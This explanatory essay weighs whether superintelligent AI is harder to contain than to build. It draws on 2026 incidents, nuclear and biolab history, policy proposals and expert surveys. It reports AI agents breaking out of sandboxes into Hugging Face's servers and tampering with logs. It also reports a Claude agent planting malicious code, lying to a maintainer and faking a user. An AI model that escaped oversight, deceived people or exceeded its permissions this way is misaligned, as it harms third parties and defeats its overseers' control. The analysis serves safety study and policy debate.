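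METR had access to much more internal information for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company had probably already crossed it.

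The October judgement casts doubt on whether containment is keeping up. If limited capabilities are the main protection, a company loses some of that protection each time it builds a more capable model, and has to improve its safeguards just to keep the risk the same.

### Capable models or careless boxes

Some commentators think the incidents of 2026 mainly show bad security. LeCun called them preventable and blamed the design of the sandboxes. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, Rosenquist (2026) says AI companies are technically brilliant but lack experience and leadership in cybersecurity, which is a different discipline.

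*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, tries to assess the dispute from outside AI research. He points out that an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May and did nothing. When the company rebuilt the crashed service in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. He also mentions similar cases at Anthropic and Google.

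The tests were also badly designed, which was avoidable. OpenAI gave agents tasks that might have no solution, let them reason for a very long time and gave them no reliable way to stop. Anthropic's partner told the models that they were in a simulation and didn't say which systems were off limits. A model that is told to break into computers and given poor information about which ones is likely to cause trouble even if it isn't trying to escape.

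Others think this explanation lets people avoid the main lesson. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the July incident the first publicly known case in which a system of AI agents designed and carried out such an attack by itself, and says few people seem ready to accept what it implies. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. They then defeated the ordinary security of Hugging Face, which had no part in building the test or in its mistakes.

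OpenAI sells models, so it has some interest in emphasising how capable they are rather than the warning its staff overlooked. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the company's first announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first". But OpenAI's August account includes the overlooked warning and the missing monitors, and Hugging Face's servers were compromised, so the incident cannot be dismissed as publicity.

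The two explanations are compatible, because an escape requires both a gap and a model able to use it. OpenAI's software service could reach the internet before any agent knew how to exploit it. A weaker model would not have used that gap, and a stronger sandbox might have held the same model. If carelessness was the main cause, companies can solve the problem with existing security methods, but if capability was the main cause, each new model may find gaps that careful engineers had no reason to suspect.

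The September escape makes the first possibility less comforting. A fault in the network settings allowed it, even though OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening its defences at great expense, with the whole industry watching. If a company can still leave a gap under those conditions, any realistic box has to withstand ordinary mistakes. Layered barriers are the usual answer, and after September OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

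### How to tell the explanations apart

Most experiments so far have changed the model's behaviour, not the strength of the box. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction came from giving a model different instructions and software. Anthropic compared models with different training in the same scenario. Researchers have learned a good deal from these results about which models will try to do something forbidden. To learn which boxes can hold a model that does try, they would have to test the same model in stronger boxes, then test stronger models in the same box.

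OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, in the autumn of 2026, the company rebuilt its training environment to work offline and set its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. OpenAI strengthened its defences as it resumed training.

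These findings favour the capability explanation more than the July incident does, because the engineers knew what they were defending against and the models still found gaps. They don't settle the matter, because OpenAI had ordered the models to attack and given them a lot of computing power, and getting past one barrier doesn't mean they could get past all of them. Finding flaws before a dangerous model does is also a success for the defenders.

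Later rounds should better show whether carelessness or capability is the main problem. If it is carelessness, stronger models should find fewer and fewer gaps in a well-maintained box, mostly familiar faults such as missing updates and wrong settings. If it is capability, each stronger model should find serious new flaws in a box that had held the previous one. Giving human security experts the same access and time would also help, because flaws they find easily suggest poor work by the builders, while flaws that only the models find suggest a limit on what human builders can foresee.

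Outsiders learn about most escapes only when a company chooses to disclose them. The number of reported incidents could rise because models are escaping more often or because companies are looking harder, as Anthropic did when it searched old transcripts. To tell which, outsiders would need companies to publish the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, and someone independent to check them.

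### Short of superintelligence

None of these models outperformed the best humans in almost every intellectual field, though they were very good at some things. OpenAI has organised 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, and the July agents found flaws that professional engineers had missed. But they also crashed the service they depended on, interfered with each other's work and spent days trying to improve a score that they could not improve. Mythos 5 did not try to hide its attack.

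Cotra calculates that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation starts from an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 and assumes no new obstacle appears, so it is a reason to prepare but not a firm forecast.

If today's models can break a box, it will probably not hold a more capable system that tries equally hard. But a box that holds today's models might still fail against a superintelligence, which could use methods that none of them discovered. A success in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence about containing a superintelligence than the failures of 2026 are, unless the developers could explain why the box should hold against a stronger system.

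The way people discovered the July escape may not work with more capable systems either. OpenAI first investigated because the agents sent so much traffic that they crashed a server. A system that understood its situation better could have used the same gap while drawing less attention.

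## The record with other dangerous technologies

The AI companies of 2026 built capable models before they could reliably contain them. The record with earlier hazards is mixed. Physicists put the controls inside the first nuclear reactor before they started it. But smallpox and SARS have escaped from laboratories with strict safety rules.

### A reactor with its controls inside

Enrico Fermi's team started Chicago Pile-1 on December 2, 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the team could start the reaction by pulling out rods covered in cadmium and stop it by pushing one back in.

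The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes the other precautions. One rod would drop in automatically if the reaction grew too strong. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut a rope that held back an emergency rod, and a squad on a platform was ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. But the reactor had no radiation shielding or cooling system, and according to UChicago News, nobody told the mayor of Chicago about the experiment.

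Fermi's confidence came mostly from what he knew about the pile. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) records that his group built 30 smaller experimental piles first. From measurements of the unfinished pile, he predicted almost exactly how many bricks it would need to sustain a reaction. On the day of the experiment, he correctly predicted where the instrument readings would level off each time the last rod came out a little further.

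He also knew how fast the reaction would grow. A chain reaction's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The pile's k reached 1.0006, so each round of fissions was 0.06% larger than the last. At that rate, a reaction doubles in about 1,155 rounds. If every neutron came out instantly, a round would take about a thousandth of a second or less, and the reaction would double in little more than a second, at most.

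However, about 0.65% of the neutrons come out seconds later. Without them, the factor would have been 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, and the reaction would have died out. It could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, doubling about every two minutes, which left plenty of time to push in a rod. Past a factor of roughly 1.0065, the instant neutrons alone would have kept the reaction growing, too fast for any person to react in time. Fermi knew this threshold and stayed well below it.

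*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits this understanding rather than the visible precautions with preventing a disaster. It concedes that Fermi could have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb also thought they understood their device, but it exploded with three times the expected force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert.

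The reactor is a strong example of builders who could also control what they built, because Fermi could use the same theory to work out how to start the reaction and how to stop it. AI developers have no comparable theory. They can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more training, but not which abilities it will gain. The reactor also didn't try to keep its control rods out, so Fermi didn't have to bargain with it as the fisherman does with Disney's atomic genie.

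In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) looks for something in AI development that plays the same role as a reactor's late neutrons. Training a model takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and some steps wait for a person's approval. Pesce argues that these delays keep progress slow enough for institutions to respond, but that competition and new training methods are reducing them. Unlike a reactor's late neutrons, an approval step lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it.

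Turchin borrows another part of a nuclear plant, the detectors that pick up a rise in neutrons before it does any damage. He wants monitors to catch the moment when an AI first decides to work against its makers. The AI can't hide that decision before making it, so the thought might be readable briefly, perhaps for only a thousandth of a second. But an AI, unlike neutrons, may respond to being monitored. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs.

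### Escapes from laboratories

Pathogen laboratories have a much longer record, and the microbes they handle can multiply after they escape. These laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 3, workers usually handle microbes inside ventilated cabinets, in rooms where the air flows inwards. At level 4, workers also wear sealed suits or use fully sealed cabinets.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it but recovered. Investigators were confident that the virus had come from that laboratory, and a government inquiry thought it had probably travelled through a service duct. A court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and nobody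 has established for certain how the virus escaped containment.

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus escaped from three laboratories. The numbers below come from *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), and the biosafety levels come from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

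| Laboratory | Date | Biosafety level | People exposed | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | 3 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 4 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | 3 | 747 | 11 |

Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors, including the one from the laboratory with the highest level of protection. In Beijing, the infection reached people who had never worked in the laboratory, and the mother of an infected researcher died. Health officials ended each outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts.

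The same review found 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. Procedural errors caused ten and an engineering failure caused one, while the reports gave no cause for the other five. The largest escape by far was from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from livestock. The list also includes old vials of smallpox virus that US Food and Drug Administration staff found during a laboratory move in 2014, in a cold store on the National Institutes of Health campus. The review treats the find as a sign of poor stock-keeping.

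### How often laboratories fail

Nobody knows the worldwide rate of laboratory accidents. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that few countries require laboratories to report them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that none of the earlier lists of events is complete. A 2025 review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counts 712 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2024 but notes that most causes are unknown or under-reported.

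Canada has some of the best data because its laboratories must report incidents by law. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 incidents between 2016 and 2022 in which someone was exposed to a pathogen or toxin. The rate peaked at 9.44 incidents per 100 licences in 2018 and fell to 3.72 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, a laboratory would have about a 68% chance of going ten years without an exposure. Of the 781 people exposed, 96% did not become infected. No incident reached the most severe category, though laboratories rated severity themselves.

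American figures follow a similar pattern. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories sent the government 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. A release can be as small as an exposure inside the laboratory. Eleven reports involved infections, and no one infected died or passed the disease on. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, says this work has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public since the program began in 2003.

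That record covers only regulated laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says the United States has no overarching law with enforceable penalties outside this programme, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. It adds that many existing rules were responses to particular events.

The laboratories' outer defences explain much of this record. Small failures are common, but most exposed people in Canada saw a doctor or received treatment within a week, and many microbes don't spread easily from person to person. A laboratory can therefore have a good record even if its staff regularly make mistakes. An AI company could hope for the same if it could detect and reverse small escapes.

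These laboratories failed because of ordinary mistakes, with no opponent trying to exploit them. A virus doesn't look for a leaking pipe, learn from a failed attempt or persuade a technician to leave a door open. An AI system that searched for such mistakes would probably find more of them. The AI developer's task is easier in one respect, because a large model needs expensive computers that somebody can switch off, while a virus can multiply in any susceptible person.

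### Asilomar

In the 1970s, biologists tried to agree on containment before a hazard existed. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

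The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sorted experiments into four grades of risk, from minimal to high, and said that a few were too dangerous to attempt with the containment then available. Cabinets and controlled air pressure would provide a physical barrier, and researchers would add a biological one by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama needed more than a year to develop such a strain, much longer than people at the meeting had expected.

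The National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, because the feared harms had not appeared. Asilomar shows that a research field can stop, agree on rules and start again. It is weaker evidence that the containment worked, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and poor containment might have looked just as successful.

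AI companies have adopted the principle of matching safeguards to risk. OpenAI sorts models into risk levels, and Anthropic modelled its original AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels. But biologists could grade an experiment before doing it by looking at where the genes came from and which organism would carry them. AI developers measure many of a model's dangerous abilities only after training it.

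The weakened bacteria were also still useful, which a weakened AI might not be. They could still copy DNA, which was all the researchers needed from them. An AI too weak to escape a sandbox may also be too weak for the programming and research its customers pay for. Bacteria can mutate, so Curtiss gave his strain several separate defects, but a bacterium can't study its defects and work out how to repair them, the way a very capable AI might.

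### Technologies that nobody can recall

People also use the genie phrase for inventions that have spread too widely for anyone to withdraw. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, but nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

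The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, rather than working out the design. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to secret weapons research to design a bomb, and within about three years they produced a design that experts judged workable. But they had no material to build it with. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a large industrial plant that other governments can often detect. Treaties and inspections work partly because they can focus on a few scarce materials.

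A trained AI model is much easier to spread. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. The person who copies it doesn't need to repeat the training, and the original owner still has the model. Running it requires a powerful server, but not the tens of thousands of chips that a leading company might use to train a new one.

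In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest models on sale, and further behind the models that leading companies have built but not released. If that gap stays the same, a leading company that contains a dangerous ability gives the world some months to prepare. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can get the same ability from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

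Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, and the United States has tried to restrict them. Chinese developers got around its export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule might widen the gap between Chinese and American developers. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad.

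The rule slows the training of new models but can't affect the ones people have already downloaded. It also targets one country, so it doesn't stop an American company from training or publishing a dangerous model. Chips are harder to control than weapons-grade uranium because companies worldwide have legitimate uses for them, and better training methods keep reducing the number needed to reach a given level of ability.

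### Suleyman's case for containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies nearly always become cheaper and spread. He treats nuclear weapons as a rare and partial exception. He still concludes that people must find a way to contain AI, by which he means that society must be able to limit it and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports that he wanted governments to license powerful systems.

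By January 2026 he was running Microsoft's AI division and using "containment" more narrowly, to mean limits on what a system can do. LatestLY reports that he urged companies to put containment ahead of full alignment. *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his post, which argued that "you can't steer something you can't control" and that unless containment comes first, "alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

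The incidents of 2026 give him some support. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave, but an offline network would have stopped the model even without that warning. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, also has doubts about relying on alignment. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), he says that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

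But the evidence for containment has the same gap. If Chalmers and Yampolskiy are right that no box will hold a superintelligence for long, then a company that followed Suleyman's rule could never build one. Yet Suleyman wants to build one. He told the BBC in December 2025 that he believed in a "humanist" superintelligence that is "always aligned to human interest" (The National, 2025). His position is consistent if the box only has to hold while developers test and align the system, but alignment would still have to succeed before the box failed.

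Turchin objects that boxing is a local solution, since other developers may fail to box their systems through neglect or malice. Suleyman's book is about this problem, which one company can't solve by containing its own models. His employer, Microsoft, is also under commercial pressure. Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* reports that he expects competing at the frontier to cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade, and that critics doubt that safety pledges can survive such competition. Suleyman replies that Microsoft has a reputation for being careful.

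In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether it makes sense to talk of controlling a superintelligence, but adds that anyone who managed it would be enormously powerful. Successful containment would therefore leave the public dependent on whoever controlled the system.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

Several proposals would turn Suleyman's order into a rule by barring developers from building further until they had shown they could contain the result. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its Preparedness Framework. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, Nolan (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended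 target given only a general goal. OpenAI says it will then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

After the Hugging Face break-in, several safety advocates told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed this line. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the advocates. But he noted that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", so someone could argue that the ones used in July were not serious enough.

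The promise assumes that OpenAI can recognise a Critical model in time and can judge in advance which safeguards would be enough. In July, the models broke into another company during the tests meant to measure their abilities, which showed a problem with the first assumption. The second depends on OpenAI's own judgement. Read literally, the promise requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to prove to anyone else that its safeguards work. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remained the foundation.

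By December OpenAI had rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training in August and September, but it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It evidently considers its safeguards good enough, and because its promise was voluntary, it makes that judgment itself.

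### Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

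The plan assumes that evaluators can usually find a serious problem within two or three months. That would have been long enough to find OpenAI's message board, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its four incidents. A waiting period is also most useful if people know what to look for. Fermi could use his instruments and calculations to predict what would happen when he pulled out the next rod, and his lunch break did not make the reactor any safer. Evaluators have no equivalent calculation for a new model, although they would have time to run more tests.

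The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, overlaps with Amodei's plan. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As of early December, the act had one Republican backer, and Congress had not passed it or any rival bills.

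A speed limit works only if containment can catch up given more time, which is plausible for network faults but much less certain for a superintelligence. Liability makes the developer pay if containment fails, so nobody has to prove in advance that it will hold. Pesce thinks insurers could then control risky development by raising their prices, which they can do much faster than a parliament can change a law. That might work for damage on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but it can't work for a disaster too large for the developer and its insurer to pay for, or one that leaves nobody to claim.

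### Calls for a ban

A ban would put the burden of proof on the builders. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States.

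The statement leaves open whether anyone can show in advance that a superintelligence would be controllable. The ban is temporary only if scientists can show this. The evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems, since nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence to test it. Fermi had evidence of this kind, because he could predict from theory how a large pile would differ from the 30 small ones. Without such a theory, tests on weaker models may be a poor guide to a system that can find ways to escape that the weaker models could not.

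Opponents answer that a ban would be hard to define and enforce. No agreed line separates a very capable AI from a superintelligence. Lawmakers could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. But the limit would have to fall as training methods improved, and governments would have to track large stocks of chips in many countries. Opponents also fear that a ban would drive research underground, leaving the people who build the most dangerous systems with less outside help in containing them.

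## What experts say when asked to compare the two problems

The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build and control it safely. Scientists are far from agreeing. The main surveys of AI researchers have not included a question about whether a superintelligence would be harder to contain than to build, but one series has included a related question since 2016.

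### How hard researchers think alignment is

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included a passage by Stuart Russell on why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Russell writes that an AI's goals may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources to do its task. He likens the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

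The surveys then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?"

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Much harder | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 31% | 36% |
| As hard | 29% | 30% |
| Easier | 9% | 10% |
| Much easier | 5% | 3% |

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023, it wrote to authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 (15%) of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied. Each person received only some of the questions, and 1,274 answered this one in 2023.

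In both years, 57% thought the problem was harder or much harder than others in AI, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Opinion had changed more between 2016, when only 9% chose "much harder", and the first of these surveys. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

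These answers record what experts thought before the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts wrote in its October 2025 *FAQ* on methods that it had run another survey in 2024 and would publish the results soon. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a panel that forecast when AGI would arrive and how AI would affect society. Neither forecast shows how hard the panel thinks a superintelligence would be to control.

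The AI Impacts results suggest that most researchers consider alignment harder than a typical problem in their field. But building a superintelligence might require solving many typical problems together. So a researcher could think alignment is harder than robotics and still expect someone to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The question also reveals little about experts' views on containment, since someone could think it very hard to give an AI the right goals but quite easy to keep it on an isolated computer. Russell's passage is relevant to containment mainly because of his claim that capable systems will try to acquire resources, which would give them a reason to escape.

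### Questions about control

AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It asked others how likely this was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction from that one cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested two explanations. The difference could be chance, since different people had answered each question, or a specific story may have seemed more plausible than a vague one. Fewer than 170 people answered each question that year. In 2023, 1,321 people answered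 the general question and 661 answered the one about control. The medians were the same as in 2022, so chance is now a weaker explanation.

The 2023 survey also asked what the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would be like. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking action to gain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. If this is right, a box will more often have to stop a system looking for a shortcut than one trying to gain power. The Hugging Face break-in fits this, if Schneier and Raghavan are right that the model was only trying to get a high score.

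### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference, and estimates that about 10% responded. Of the 111 people in the sample, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

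Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to cluster into two groups. People who see AI as a controllable tool think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Many respondents held some beliefs from each group.

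One of Field's statements is closer to containment than the AI Impacts question: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Only 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. The safety researchers' average comes from at most about ten people, many of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's research.

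Many respondents did not know the safety literature well. When asked about "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, though Field's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it. Similarly, 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, or knew only the name. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods.

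Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks were overstated. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed. This result only weakly supports the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause, though a few minutes' reading is a small test.

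The best-known experts disagree about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. All of them have argued about these ideas for years, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the disagreement.

### Hinton and Christiano in Toronto

For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. His reasons, as the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, were that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want, and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.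 He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

The comparison with nature has a weakness, because people design the AI systems they want to control and animals don't design each other. Hinton's other reason partly addresses this. He argued that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals they intended, so designing it may not give them the control they expect.

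Paul Christiano gave the lectures. He proposed the encrypted box in 2010 and later helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

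Christiano's main reason is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. He described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent put malicious code on a public website for software projects. When a maintainer of the software stood in its way, the agent lied about what it had done and created a fake user to vouch for the code. Unlike the models that got out through a gap in a network, this agent tried to manipulate a person, as the AI does in the AI-box games.

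A week later, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slows down. He cited METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

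These figures are close to a comparison of the two problems. Assuming a takeover requires a superintelligence, they imply that if somebody builds one within the year, the chance of a takeover within the year is about 30%. This calculation is rough because Christiano attached different conditions to the two estimates, and it doesn't count the chance that a system built this year takes over later.

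He is also worried about release. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He admits that few people share this view.

### Reasons for thinking control achievable

LeCun agrees with Hinton that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, but he trusts engineers to choose the goals, and Pinker trusts them to test what they build. Both arguments would be stronger if developers could set a model's goals and check that they had succeeded.

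*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) offers a more technical reason for confidence. It separates "strategic" catastrophes, which it considers the unsafe kind, from "agnostic" ones, and proves that, by its definition, most machine-learning algorithms in practical use do not have the strategic problem. The proof covers only most of the methods used in 2020, so it doesn't show that the agents of 2026 are safe. One of Severin Field's respondents made a related argument that language models have broad understanding but no motives or objectives of their own.

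Yampolskiy takes the opposite view, that control becomes harder as capability grows. He also reports a suggestion that AI safety may be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as creating general intelligence. If so, people could not expect to solve safety before they could build the dangerous system. They could then ask that system for help, but would face the same difficulty as with Good's proviso.

### How far to trust the answers

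Small changes in wording can change an estimate enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 study that asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues note that the participants were college graduates, and that AI researchers' training might make them less susceptible to this effect. The question about how hard alignment is avoids this problem because it doesn't ask for a number, but its respondents had just read an argument that AI is dangerous and no counterargument.

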